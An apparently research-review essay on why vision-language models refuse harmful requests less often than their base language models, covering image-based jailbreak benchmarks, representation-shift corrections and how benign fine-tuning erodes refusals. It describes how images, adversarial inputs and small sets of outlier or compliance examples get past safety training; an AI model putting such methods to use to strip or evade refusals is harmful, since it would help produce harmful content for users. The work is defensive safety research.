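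No independent comparison of a 2025 or 2026 VLM's safety with that of its own base language model seems to exist, though one in an appendix could easily have been missed. The lack of a comparison matters most for models such as Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, whose developers trained all the weights on far more data than LLaVA's developers used. Phi-4-Multimodal is a poor guide to those models, because its base language model stayed frozen.

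## Can safety fail when the language model's weights have not changed?

Safety can fail even when the language model's weights have not changed, if the request includes an image. A frozen language model still refuses the text-only requests it refused before, but VLMs built around one answer some harmful requests that come with images. Forgetting therefore can't be the only reason VLMs are less safe than their base language models.

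Without an image, a LLaVA-type model runs the same language model f on the same text embeddings emb(q), so its refusals stay the same. This assumes that the system prompt and sampling settings are unchanged and that any parts added to the language model are inactive. Flamingo can meet the last condition because its gates can turn off the added cross-attention layers for text-only tasks, as Dai and colleagues point out.

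When a question q comes with an image, the model computes f([Z; emb(q)]), where the image tokens Z are unlike anything in its safety training. Each text token is represented by one of a fixed set of word vectors, about 32,000 in Vicuna, whereas an image token can be almost any list of 4,096 numbers. Self-attention carries information from the image into the hidden states of the question, including the final one, from which the model predicts either "I'm sorry" or the start of an answer.

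This argument shows only that refusals can fail. They might also carry over, because language models often cope well with unfamiliar inputs.

### Two models with a frozen language model

MiniGPT-4 is a useful test case because its developers trained only a linear layer and left its language model, Vicuna, frozen. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured its attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench. They also tested LLaVA-1.5, whose language model changed in stage two.

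| Form of the request | MiniGPT-4 7B (frozen) | LLaVA-1.5 7B (trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 52.7% | 49.2% |
| With a generated picture | 48.0% | 45.4% |
| With a picture of written words | 72.0% | 69.3% |
| With both in one image | 72.4% | 70.5% |

The two models respond to images in almost the same way. Pictures of written words raise the attack success rate (ASR) by 19.3 points in MiniGPT-4 and 20.1 in LLaVA-1.5, while generated pictures slightly lower it in both. The rise in MiniGPT-4 can't come from changes to the language model, because its weights stayed the same.

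The ASR levels are less reliable than the pattern. Zou and colleagues searched for refusal phrases and counted every other answer as harmful, even if the model had misunderstood the request, as MiniGPT-4 could easily do. Yang and colleagues trained their own version of MiniGPT-4 on incomplete data and left this benchmark out because the model couldn't follow its instructions. On FigStep, which also uses pictures of harmful writing, Zou and colleagues measured an ASR of 12.5% for MiniGPT-4, compared with 62.4% for LLaVA-1.5. A phrase search doesn't show whether MiniGPT-4 refused those requests or apologised for being unable to read them.

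The effect is also larger for the most harmful requests than it is on average. Zou and colleagues list LLaVA-1.5's results for eight of the 13 scenarios, including fraud and malware. These average about 22% on text and 53% with written words. The other five, which include legal opinions and financial advice, must therefore average over 90% in both conditions.

InstructBLIP also keeps its language model frozen. For *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) collected 20,531 pictures on seven topics, including pornography, blood, guns and cigarettes. They gave each VLM either a picture or a caption of it and asked the model to describe the harmful content. The table shows the share of safe responses, averaged over the topics.

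| VLM | Base language model, caption | VLM, caption | VLM, picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP (frozen) | 23.5% | 22.8% | 0.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 Mistral (trained) | 33.8% | 33.0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat (trained) | 75.9% | 74.6% | 4.6% |

InstructBLIP's rates for captions should match Vicuna's exactly, so the difference of 0.7 points must come from sampling or the test settings. The other two models changed by about as much, so this test shows no clear forgetting in them. All three models almost never refused pictures. The test doesn't measure danger well, because describing a photograph of a cigarette is harmless, but it shows that a model that still refuses text may not refuse images.

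### The cost in visual skill

Freezing the language model limits what a VLM can learn about images. Dai and colleagues trained their cross-attention model NVLM-X with the language model both frozen and unfrozen, and chose the unfrozen version as their final model.

| Test | 34B frozen | 34B trained | 72B frozen | 72B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (VQAv2) | 83.8 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 85.2 |
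| Visual mathematics (MathVista) | 51.8 | 59.2 | 60.6 | 64.6 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 74.4 | 79.4 | 76.2 | 82.9 |
| Documents (DocVQA) | 73.2 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 82.9 |
| Reading text in images (OCRBench, out of 1,000) | 696 | 802 | 722 | 828 |

Freezing the language model barely lowered scores on everyday photographs but lowered them considerably on charts, documents and other images with text. The drop in visual mathematics was 7.4 points for the smaller model and 4.0 for the larger, but on OCRBench it was 106 points at both sizes.

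Freezing the language model during instruction fine-tuning reduces performance more in LLaVA-type models than in models with cross-attention layers. Dai and colleagues note that LLaVA-type models then perform poorly on visual tasks, because the projector is too small to learn enough by itself. Cross-attention layers have far more weights than the projector.

Training on text-only data can also preserve text skills, as it did in NVLM-D, but freezing the language model's weights guarantees that refusals of text-only requests stay the same too. However, freezing makes the model somewhat worse at reading documents, and developers still have to test its safety with images.

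### Is the modality gap to blame?

One possible cause is the modality gap. If image tokens lie far from anything the language model met in safety training, a larger gap might lead to more unsafe answers. Yang and colleagues tested this with the Modality Integration Rate (MIR), which measures the gap over all layers:

MIR = log Σₖ FID(ω(aₖvₖ), ω(aₖtₖ))

- vₖ and tₖ are the hidden states of the image tokens and the text tokens at layer k.
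- aₖ is a scaling factor that gives the text vectors an average length of 1.
- ω removes outliers.
- FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the average and spread of two sets of vectors.

When each value is a single number, FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the spreads. If image values have an average of 3 and a spread of 2, while text values have an average of 0 and a spread of 1, FID is 9 + 1 = 10. Despite its name, a higher MIR means that images and text are less well integrated.

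Yang and colleagues measured MIR after image-text pretraining and again after instruction fine-tuning, and compared both with the ASR on HADES after fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.78 for MIR after pretraining and 0.71 for MIR after fine-tuning.

This correlation between the gap and safety is very weak evidence. The paper mentions five models but names only four, and one of those, MiniGPT-4, is missing from the appendix's list of MIR values. That list covers five outside models: four versions of LLaVA-1.5, and ShareGPT4V, which has the same design but better captions. The LLaVA versions share pretrained projectors, so the five listed models have only three different MIR values after pretraining. Even with five independent models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The models also differ in size and training data, which could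 affect both the gap and safety.

The researchers cite a correlation of 0.93 between MIR before and after fine-tuning as evidence that the gap persists after pretraining. The correlation calculated from the appendix values is about 0.86 for the five outside models. Fine-tuning also affects MIR. Both 7B versions of LLaVA start at 3.35, but full fine-tuning lowers this to 3.09 and LoRA raises it to 3.81.

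### Making image vectors more like words

An experiment that changes the gap is more informative than a correlation. Yang and colleagues' method, ReGap, adds a penalty to image-text pretraining. For an image with m tokens and a caption with n tokens, the penalty is the average squared distance between every image vector vₐ and every word vector t_b at the input to the language model:

L_sim = (1 / mn) Σₐ Σ_b ‖vₐ − t_b‖²

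L_total = L_caption + α L_sim

L_caption is the usual captioning loss. The researchers choose α early in training so that the two terms are about the same size, then hold it fixed. Before this change, the distances between image and word vectors were more than 30 times as large as those between word vectors.

The penalty compares every patch with every word, so it pulls each patch towards the caption's average word vector. Only the captioning loss keeps the patches distinct. ReGap therefore mainly changes the region that image vectors occupy, much like the projector that Gröger and colleagues built from summary statistics.

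The table gives the ASR for LLaVA-1.5 7B with LoRA. The text-only figures are for Vicuna.

| Test | Text only | LLaVA-1.5 | With ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, generated images | 26.1% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| HADES, adversarial images | 26.1% | 59.1% | 48.0% |
| HADES, photographs from the web | 26.1% | 68.3% | 52.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated pictures | 2.6% | 31.4% | 29.8% |
| MM-SafetyBench, written words | 2.6% | 30.4% | 25.9% |
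| MM-SafetyBench, both | 2.6% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| FigStep | 0.5% | 59.0% | 58.8% |
| Average | 12.4% | 50.4% | 44.8% |

On average, ReGap closed 5.6 points of the 38-point gap between text-only Vicuna and LLaVA, or about 15%. HADES gives a fairer comparison than MM-SafetyBench and FigStep because, in this version, the text itself contains the harmful request. On HADES, ReGap closed about 28% of the gap.

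The average score on ten visual tests fell slightly, from 49.6 to 48.5. The score for reading text in photographs fell more, from 58.2 to 55.6.

ReGap had a larger effect on MiniGPT-4, reducing its average attack success rate on HADES from 54.4% to 30.1%. Because the language model is frozen, the whole change must come from the different image vectors it received. This is good evidence that projector training alone can affect safety.

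However, most of the drop came from adversarial images, where the ASR fell from 59.5% to 14.8%. Attackers optimise such images against a particular model, so a new projector may make old ones less effective even if the gap does not change. On the other two kinds of image, the average ASR fell from about 52% to 38%. Yang and colleagues checked by hand that the answers were reasonable, but they report visual test scores only for LLaVA. MiniGPT-4 may have become safer partly because the images influenced its answers less.

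The modality gap probably contributes to unsafe answers, but other results suggest that it's a modest part of the problem and that its link to safety isn't simple. When the researchers applied the penalty to the first three layers or the last layer instead of the input, the ASR on HADES photographs fell only to about 63%, and on generated images it rose to about 70%. Applying the penalty during instruction fine-tuning also helped less, and sometimes the model stopped producing useful output. Replacing the vision encoder with RobustCLIP, which is trained to resist adversarial images, cut LLaVA's average ASR to 43.9% without targeting the gap.

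### Subtracting the effect of an image

Other researchers have left the projector alone and corrected hidden states while the model answers. They focus on representation shift, the change in a request's hidden states when someone adds an image. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, argue that this shift stops the language model's refusals from working. Their method, CMRM, tries to reverse it:

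h* = h + α(h_text − h_blank)

Here h is the hidden state at the final position for the request with its image, h_text is the state for the request alone, and h_blank is the state for the request with a meaningless image. The term in brackets is the negative of the shift that a meaningless image causes in the hidden state. With α = 1, the correction removes that shift but keeps any effect specific to the actual image.

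They tested it on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful written requests with harmless images. LLaVA-1.5 7B gave these results:

| Input | ASR |
|---|---|
| Request with its image | 61.53% |
| Request with a blank image | 56.87% |
| Request alone | 1.91% |
| Request with its image, corrected by one direction for all requests | 5.41% |
| Request with its image, corrected for each request separately | 3.15% |

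LLaVA's language model changed in stage two, so this isn't a test of a frozen language model, but the first three rows all use the same weights. Any forgetting would also affect requests without images, so it can account for at most 1.91 points of the 61.53% on this test, and the image must account for the rest.

The correction had little effect on general ability. When the researchers corrected each request separately, accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 68.0% to 66.1%. A correction twice as strong pushed the hidden states too far and damaged the model's answers.

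The cause is less clear from this result. If the test image is blank, h equals h_blank, and with α = 1 the formula gives h* = h_text. The correction then replaces the state with the one the model would have without an image. The ASR on blank images fell to 1.24%, close to the rate for text alone. This shows that the final position's hidden states largely determine whether the model refuses, but it doesn't show which part of the shift was responsible.

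The correction also did more than undo the image's effect. On a second set, which paired jailbreak prompts with unrelated photographs, LLaVA's ASR was 12.73% without an image and 21.52% with one. After the correction it was 4.55%, below the text-only rate, so the method seems to have added caution that the model didn't have before.

CMRM is much less effective when the harm isn't in the text. In Yang and colleagues' tests on HADES, MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, it reduced LLaVA's average ASR only from 50.4% to 45.2%, and on FigStep the ASR rose from 59.0% to 62.8%. The formula suggests that this happens because FigStep's written request is harmless, so moving the hidden state towards the text-only version brings it closer to a request that the model has no reason to refuse.

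### Using a caption to restore refusals

Xu and colleagues studied this problem by comparing images with captions. To find the layers where the model begins to refuse harmful text, they converted the final position's hidden state at every layer into word probabilities and identified the first layer where a word such as "sorry" gained more probability than any other word. Blocking attention to the harmful words reduced refusals more in those layers than elsewhere. In the same layers, the hidden states of images and their captions were not very similar.

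They then added the average hidden state of the caption to each image token:

vₖ ← vₖ + mean(t₁, …, t_m)

The models refused harmful pictures more often, especially when the researchers did this in the layers where refusals begin. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that poor alignment between images and text had prevented the refusals. But the average caption state contains information about the harmful words, which already trigger refusals in text, so the model may be responding to the caption instead of the picture. Adding captions of unrelated harmful pictures would be a useful control. If refusals rose just as much, the match between the picture and its caption would not be the reason.

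Xu and colleagues also built this idea into training. Their method, text-guided alignment (TGA), finds a text related to each image and puts it in the input. It then adds a loss at every layer:

L_guide = Σⱼ [−cos(Iⱼ, Cⱼ) + log(1 + exp(cos(Rⱼ, Cⱼ) − cos(Iⱼ, Cⱼ)))]

I, C and R are the average hidden states of the image, its caption and the related text, and cos is cosine similarity. The first term brings the image closer to its caption, and the second penalises the model if the related text is closer to the caption than the image is.

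A model trained this way on Mistral responded safely to 21% of the harmful pictures, averaged over the seven topics, compared with 0.9% for LLaVA-1.6 and 34% for Mistral on captions. Scores on visual tests stayed about the same or improved. This is better evidence than the caption experiment, since the model still refused more than LLaVA-1.5 when it received no related text. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of the shift, because TGA also trains all of the language model's weights in stage two, and the collection of related texts includes 5,000 harmful ones, which the model could learn from or receive in its input.

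Zou and colleagues' method, ShiftDC, needs no training. The VLM writes a caption for the image, then processes the same request with the caption in place of the image. The method removes only the part of the difference that concerns safety:

m = x_image − x_caption

x* = x_image − ((m · s) / ‖s‖²) s

The vector s runs from the average hidden state of unsafe text requests to that of safe ones. Suppose hidden states have only two dimensions, and the first measures apparent safety. If x_image is (1, 4) and x_caption is (−2, 1), their difference m is (3, 3). ShiftDC subtracts only the safety part of m, (3, 0), from x_image, which gives x* = (−2, 4). This result has the caption's value for safety and the image's value for everything else. The same holds in any number of dimensions, since x* · s equals x_caption · s.

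ShiftDC cut MiniGPT-4's attack success rate on pictures of written words from 72.0% to 43.3%. This shows that a frozen language model can refuse more of these requests once it gets a suitable signal. But the signal comes from a caption that the vision-language model writes after reading the request, and the caption may spell out the harm. The 43.3% rate is also lower than the text-only rate of 52.7%, so ShiftDC did more than cancel the image's effect.

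Zou and colleagues also found signs that a shift is only part of the explanation. They trained simple classifiers to tell safe requests from unsafe ones by their hidden states. In both MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, the classifiers were about 90% accurate on text but only about 65% accurate on requests with images, even when trained on such requests. If an image moved every hidden state by the same amount, a newly trained classifier would still separate the two groups as well as before. The lower accuracy suggests that the models also represent the difference between safe and unsafe requests less clearly when there is an image.

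### Pushing hidden states towards refusal

An image could also disable the mechanism that produces refusals. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MMALIGNER*. They used text requests to find the direction in which hidden states move when a model refuses. Then, for each model, they took 50 safe requests with images and pushed the hidden states by the same amount along that direction, opposite to it, or at right angles to it.

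| Model | Refused after push towards refusal | After opposite push | After push at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 78% | 6% | 4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 68% | 8% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 82% | 0% | 0% |

The direction learned from text therefore still triggers refusals when there is an image, so the refusal mechanism still works. The researchers also conclude that the boundary beyond which the model refuses remains valid. But they had to measure that boundary separately for text and for images, because the push needed to cause a refusal was different, so their results show that the direction carries over but not that the exact boundary does.

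Harmful requests with images often did not reach that boundary. For Qwen2.5-VL, 91.6% of harmful text requests were past it, compared with 42.6% of the same requests with images. Its refusal rate fell from 82.0% to 49.8% when the requests included images. The model usually still identified the request. When it did not refuse, 98% of its answers addressed the harmful request at least in part.

MMAligner trains the VLM to move harmful requests with images just past the boundary while leaving harmless ones where they are. Training with LoRA on 200 pairs of requests raised the average refusal rate on harmful MM-SafetyBench requests with images from 38% to 99.8% over the four models. A small, targeted change is therefore enough to produce refusals, but LoRA changes the language model's behaviour through added weights. In a comparison from the same study that is more relevant to frozen models,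 training only the connection between the vision encoder and the language model still raised refusals to 71%.

That agrees with the MiniGPT-4 results, since new image vectors alone changed how often an unchanged language model refused. However, the training data included refusals, so the connection may have learned to produce vectors that trigger them. In LLaVA-1.5, refusals rose from 25% to 60%, but the share of answers that a safety classifier judged harmless stayed at 61%. Average scores on MMBench also fell by about 10%.

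The study gives LLaVA-1.5's original refusal rate on harmful requests with images as 0.62% in one test (six of 972 requests) and 25.39% in another (196 of 772 requests drawn from the same 972). The two tests must have used different settings or scoring, so comparisons within one test are safer than comparisons between them.

### Does restoring refusals reveal the cause?

A correction can restore refusals without reversing whatever caused them to fail. Zhang, Li and colleagues showed this by pushing safe requests into refusal, where there was no failure to reverse. A large enough push in the right direction produces a refusal whatever the request.

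Suppose that a model refuses when a hidden state scores above 5 on the refusal direction. A harmful text request scores 7 and a harmless one scores 1. With an image, the harmful request scores only 3. There are at least two possible reasons:

- The image lowers every score by 4. The harmless request then scores −3. Adding 4 to both restores the original scores, and the model refuses only the harmful request.
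- The model doesn't register the harm clearly, so the harmless request scores 2, almost as much as the harmful one. Adding 4 gives 7 and 6, and the model refuses both.

The harmful request ends at 7 in both cases, so we can't tell from its refusal which explanation is right. We can test this with harmless requests instead. If a correction truly reverses the shift, the model should keep answering them, including those that look alarming.

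The evidence from newer models is mixed. Xiao and colleagues extracted directions from harmful text that Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B refused, then added them to requests with images. Many of these directions made the models more likely to refuse harmful requests, but generally made them more likely to refuse harmless ones too. At a few layers, such as layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B, the effect was much larger on harmful requests than on harmless ones. This selectivity would be hard to explain if every correction only made the model more cautious.

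The published corrections seem to have little effect on how models handle ordinary questions. ShiftDC raised the rate at which four VLMs misjudged safe requests as unsafe by at most 1.6 percentage points. But Zou and colleagues took those requests from general visual tests and LLaVA's training data, where few questions resemble harmful ones. An image version of XSTest would be a harder test.

ShiftDC is also unreliable when the harm depends on the image. Xiao and colleagues tested it on eight sets of harmful requests, and it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's ASR on five of them. On one set, where the text and the image were each harmless alone, the ASR rose from 56.7% to 86.5%. If the model never recognized a request as harmful, removing a shift can't fix that, and a caption may not either when neither input looks harmful.

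Zhang, Li and colleagues also found CMRM and ShiftDC much weaker than their own method. On LLaVA-1.5, CMRM raised the refusal rate from 25.4% to only 37.6% and ShiftDC raised it to 39.3%, and both badly reduced scores on MMBench. The comparison is unfair to both methods. The researchers applied CMRM at one layer with α = 2, although its developers had found that it worked best when applied at every layer and that α = 2 damaged the model. Their version of ShiftDC used a fixed direction instead of a caption for each image.

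Researchers could test the shift explanation more strongly by reversing the correction. They would measure how a blank image changes the model's hidden states, then add that change to the hidden states for harmful requests without an image. If the model stopped refusing these requests but otherwise behaved normally, the shift alone would be enough to cause the failure. MiniGPT-4 would suit this test because it uses Vicuna with its original weights, so weight changes in stage two couldn't affect the result.

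## Why does harmless instruction data weaken refusals?

Harmless instruction data weakens refusals because training on it changes weights that refusals depend on, and almost none of the examples reward refusing. Experiments on text-only models suggest that much of the ability to refuse survives, since training on a few examples can restore refusals. Researchers disagree about why the loss is so large. The model may forget a behaviour it is no longer trained on, it may learn from the data to always answer, or the weight changes may happen to affect the parts of the model that compute refusals.

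All of these explanations concern changes to the model's weights. Images can make refusals fail even when the weights stay the same, so the clearest evidence for these explanations comes from text-only requests.

### What each explanation predicts

Let R(w) be the model's loss on a set of refusals when its weights are w. A higher R means that the refusals are less likely. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a small amount Δ, then

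R(w + Δ) ≈ R(w) + g · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

- g is the gradient of R, which measures how fast R changes as each weight changes.
- H is the curvature of R, which measures how fast the gradient itself changes.

The term g · Δ is positive when the new data pushes the weights in a direction that makes refusals less likely, as it would if the data rewarded answering everything. The curvature term, ½ ΔᵀHΔ, can be positive even if the new data has nothing to do with refusals. Safety training leaves the weights at a point where R is low, so most moves away from that point raise R. Harmless data contains almost no refusals to pull the weights back, which is how forgetting through lack of practice happens.

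R is much more sensitive to movement in some directions than in others. If the curvature is 100 along one direction and 1 along another, a move of 0.1 raises R by 0.5 along the first and by 0.005 along the second. Refusals could therefore collapse after a small change along a sensitive direction.

| Explanation | What we would expect if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| Forgetting through lack of practice | Refusals fall more as the weights move further, whatever the new answers contain |
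| Data that always rewards answering | Adding some refusals to the data prevents much of the loss, even if the refused requests are harmless |
| Changes where refusals are computed | Freezing those weights protects refusals, and freezing others does not |

The explanations can overlap. Qi and colleagues suggested both forgetting and a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, but did not test one against the other. Other research suggests why refusals might be fragile in the first place. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* reports that safety training changes a model's weights only minimally, so a small later change could undo it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes a related idea called elasticity, in which a fine-tuned model slips back towards what it learned in pretraining because pretraining used far more data.

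### Filtering out unsafe examples

The few unsafe examples in the data can't be the main cause, since safety still fell sharply after Lee and colleagues removed the ones they could detect. They checked the questions and answers for both training stages with Llama Guard 3 and the images with a "not safe for work" detector, then removed every example that either flagged.

The test doesn't show how much those examples contribute, because the paper has no Llama 2 chat model trained on the unfiltered data. Its Vicuna results don't show this either. The Vicuna-based model has exactly the same figures as the released LLaVA-1.5, which was trained on unfiltered data, so the two may be the same model.

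### When the loss happens

Lee and colleagues also tested safety every 400 weight updates and found that the text ASR rose as training progressed. The language model is frozen during image-text pretraining, so the rise must come from instruction fine-tuning.

A gradual rise is consistent with both forgetting and a habit of answering that grows stronger with each example. The measurements may also be too far apart to show when the decline starts, since the model trains on 25,600 examples between tests at a batch size of 64.

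Text-only models can lose most of their refusals much faster than that. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 random examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. After five passes in batches of 20, or 25 weight updates, the ASR had risen from 6.2% to 75.4%. If something similar happened in a VLM, most of the damage would be done long before update 400.

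However, these training settings were harsh, and the model lost other abilities too, though it lost refusals fastest. Its accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after the same 100 examples, and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In the VLM that Lee and colleagues trained from Llama 2 chat, by contrast, average scores on other text tests did not change.

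### Do the changes fall in "safety layers"?

Earlier research on text-only models had identified layers 6 to 14 as "safety layers", which help a model recognise and refuse harmful requests. Lee and colleagues looked for changes there by giving the same harmful questions to Llama 2 chat and to the VLM trained from it. At each of the 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, they compared the two models' hidden states at the final position.

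The cosine similarity was close to 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and about 0.2 in the layers above. It fell gradually during training, though it was already fairly low in the safety layers early on.

This is only indirect evidence about the weights in those layers, because each hidden state depends on all the layers below it. If training changed only layer 3, the hidden states in layers 6 to 14 would still change, even though the weights in those layers stayed the same. The upper layers also changed more than the proposed safety layers, so the size of the change doesn't show that training affected the proposed safety layers in particular. All the questions were harmful, so the results don't show whether similarity would have fallen just as much on harmless ones.

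Freezing layers is a more direct test. The researchers repeated the training with different groups of layers frozen:

| Frozen layers | Text ASR | Image ASR | Refusals of harmless text | Visual test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 25.1% | 64.3 |
| 0 to 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 21.3% | 65.1 |
| 6 to 14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 27.4% | 65.2 |
| 15 to 31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 26.1% | 48.3 |

Freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered the text ASR by 17 points without reducing visual skill. The original Llama 2 chat had a text ASR of 10.4%, so freezing these layers prevented about a third of the increase. With Vicuna, it prevented about a quarter.

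Freezing layers 15 to 31 left the text ASR about the same and badly damaged visual skill. If freezing helped only by reducing the number of weights that can change, freezing these 17 layers should have helped more than freezing nine. The result is good evidence that which layers are frozen matters, not only how many, although the groups differ in size. Freezing nine layers at a time, starting at different depths, would show more precisely which layers matter.

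Even so, most of the loss occurred while layers 6 to 14 were frozen. Changes elsewhere in the model must also weaken refusals, perhaps by altering the safety layers' input or how later layers use their output.

Freezing had little effect on requests with images. Lee and colleagues suggest that the safety the original model had learned was mostly about text, so protecting it couldn't teach the model to respond safely to images.

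### The size of the weight updates

If refusals fail because the weights move too far, training that moves them less should do less damage. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 chat on Alpaca with different learning rates and batch sizes. The model generally became more harmful when they raised the learning rate from their standard 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and cut the batch size from 128 examples to 64, 32 or 16. Smaller batches average over fewer examples, so each update is less stable.

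Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, looked for training settings that would preserve safety. After they fine-tuned Llama 2 chat on Dolly, another set of general instructions, its ASR was 16.0%. They reduced this to 4.6% by adjusting the learning rate, batch size and related settings, and the model still learned to follow instructions about as well. They counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as harmful.

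The data hardly changed in these experiments, so its content can't explain the difference. Kim and colleagues also kept a running average of the weights during training, which holds the model closer to its starting point. That lowered the attack success rate to about 3% without any safety examples. Both results fit the idea that refusals fail when the weights move too far from where they started.

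When Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on 100 examples, the attack success rate was 75.4% with full fine-tuning and 2.4% with LoRA. After 5,000 examples, the rate with LoRA had risen to 44.8%, so LoRA delayed the damage without preventing it. A VLM trained on 665,000 examples is much closer to the 5,000-example case.

More training doesn't always do more harm. Qi and colleagues found that extra passes over the same data did not necessarily make the model more harmful, perhaps because an overfitted model is also worse at answering harmful requests. Kim and colleagues found that extra passes at a low learning rate reduced the attack success rate from 15.6% to 8.6%. But *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites another study in which harmfulness generally rose with the number of passes. It notes that most researchers run each setting only once, so some of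 the disagreement could be due to chance.

None of these experiments varied the settings while training a VLM. But when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 chat on LLaVA's data using their gentler standard settings, nearly a fifth of its answers to harmful requests became harmful. Refusals can therefore weaken substantially without a high learning rate.

### Which harmless examples do the damage?

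Some harmless datasets cause almost no loss. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 chat on three sets of general instructions:

| Dataset | Examples | Instruction-following score (out of 10) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 14,400 | 3.88 | 16.0% |
| Alpaca | 49,800 | 4.98 | 18.5% |
| ORCA | 15,000 | 4.83 | 0.0% |
| ORCA | 50,000 | 5.04 | 0.2% |

The model learned at least as much from ORCA as from similar amounts of the other data, but it kept refusing. Lack of practice at refusing can't fully explain this unless ORCA contains refusals. The researchers found that ORCA resembles safety data slightly more than the other datasets do, but by their measure the resemblance was too weak to explain the result convincingly.

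Individual examples differ even more in how much they weaken refusals. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning on 100 unusual examples with fine-tuning on 100 random ones, all from datasets with the harmful items removed. GPT-4 scored Llama 2 chat's answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

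| Training data | Harmfulness with Alpaca | Harmfulness with Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Full dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 unusual examples | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The original model scored 1.18, so the random examples did almost no damage. The unusual examples did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which raised the score to 3.55. A filter for harmful content would miss the unusual examples because they contain none.

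Training on very short answers also weakened refusals, though the resulting models gave equally short replies to harmful requests. Guan and colleagues suggest that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. Training on a one-word answer changes only those tokens, so it may disturb refusals more than training on a long answer does. This could matter for LLaVA-1.5, because over a third of the answers in its instruction data are a single word or short phrase. Nobody has tested whether those examples weaken refusals more than the longer ones.

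Harmless data can weaken refusals even without unusual examples. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples that, by one measure, conflicted least with safety training. Fine-tuning on these still raised Llama 3.1's ASR to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. In the formula above, reducing the conflict makes g · Δ smaller but leaves the curvature term.

Training on random examples barely affected Llama 2 chat in one study but removed most of Llama 3.1's refusals in the other. The studies used different models and training settings, so it isn't clear which difference matters more. For a VLM, this means the average content of a dataset is a poor guide to its effect on safety.

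The loss of refusals also varies with the kind of harm, so an average across categories could hide a large loss in one of them. Qi and colleagues found that refusals in both Llama 2 chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo were consistently more vulnerable for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories. They suggest that the original safety training may have covered these topics less well.

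### Has the model lost the ability to refuse?

A model that appears to have forgotten an ability may have lost it or may only have stopped using it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two using a small model trained on biographies of 100,000 fictional people. They taught the model to answer questions about these people, then trained it on questions about another 20,000. Within 150 updates, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

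The researchers retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, or to 96% if they waited until the end of the new training. The retraining didn't include the facts needed for the test, so the model must have kept most of them. It had lost the ability to use those facts in its answers.

Refusals can return just as quickly. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 chat on ten examples written to make it obey every instruction, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples also restored refusals after training on ordinary harmless data. Ten safety examples reduced the attack success rate to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000.

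Fast recovery is weaker evidence that a model kept its refusals than that it kept its facts. Ten examples can't teach a model thousands of biographies, but they might teach it to say "I'm sorry" to anything that sounds risky. Guo and colleagues checked the recovered models on knowledge and reading tests, which don't measure over-refusal. A better comparison would be a similar model that never had safety training. If it needed many more examples to learn to refuse, that would show the fine-tuned model had kept something from its safety training.

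Guo and colleagues also looked inside a version of Llama 3.1 to which they had given extra safety training. At each layer, they converted the hidden state into word scores and calculated

margin = highest score of a refusal word − highest score of a compliance word

Before fine-tuning on harmless data, refusal words scored higher than compliance words near the output, so the model refused. After fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose through the layers, but those of compliance words rose earlier and higher, so the model answered.

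They conclude that the decisive change is in the final layer. Copying that layer's hidden state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the margin. This was almost guaranteed, because a model computes its next token from that hidden state. The smaller effect of copying from earlier layers is more informative. It suggests that changes in later layers also matter, whereas Lee and colleagues found no benefit from freezing layers 15 to 31 in a VLM.

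Another measurement has a similar problem. After harmless fine-tuning, refusals became 11.2 times as sensitive to changes in part of the final layer, while answers to science questions became only 1.2 times as sensitive. But this sensitivity rises automatically when refusals become less likely. If a token has probability p, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p, which is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.5 when p is 0.5. The increase in sensitivity may therefore be as much a result of the lost refusals as a cause of them.

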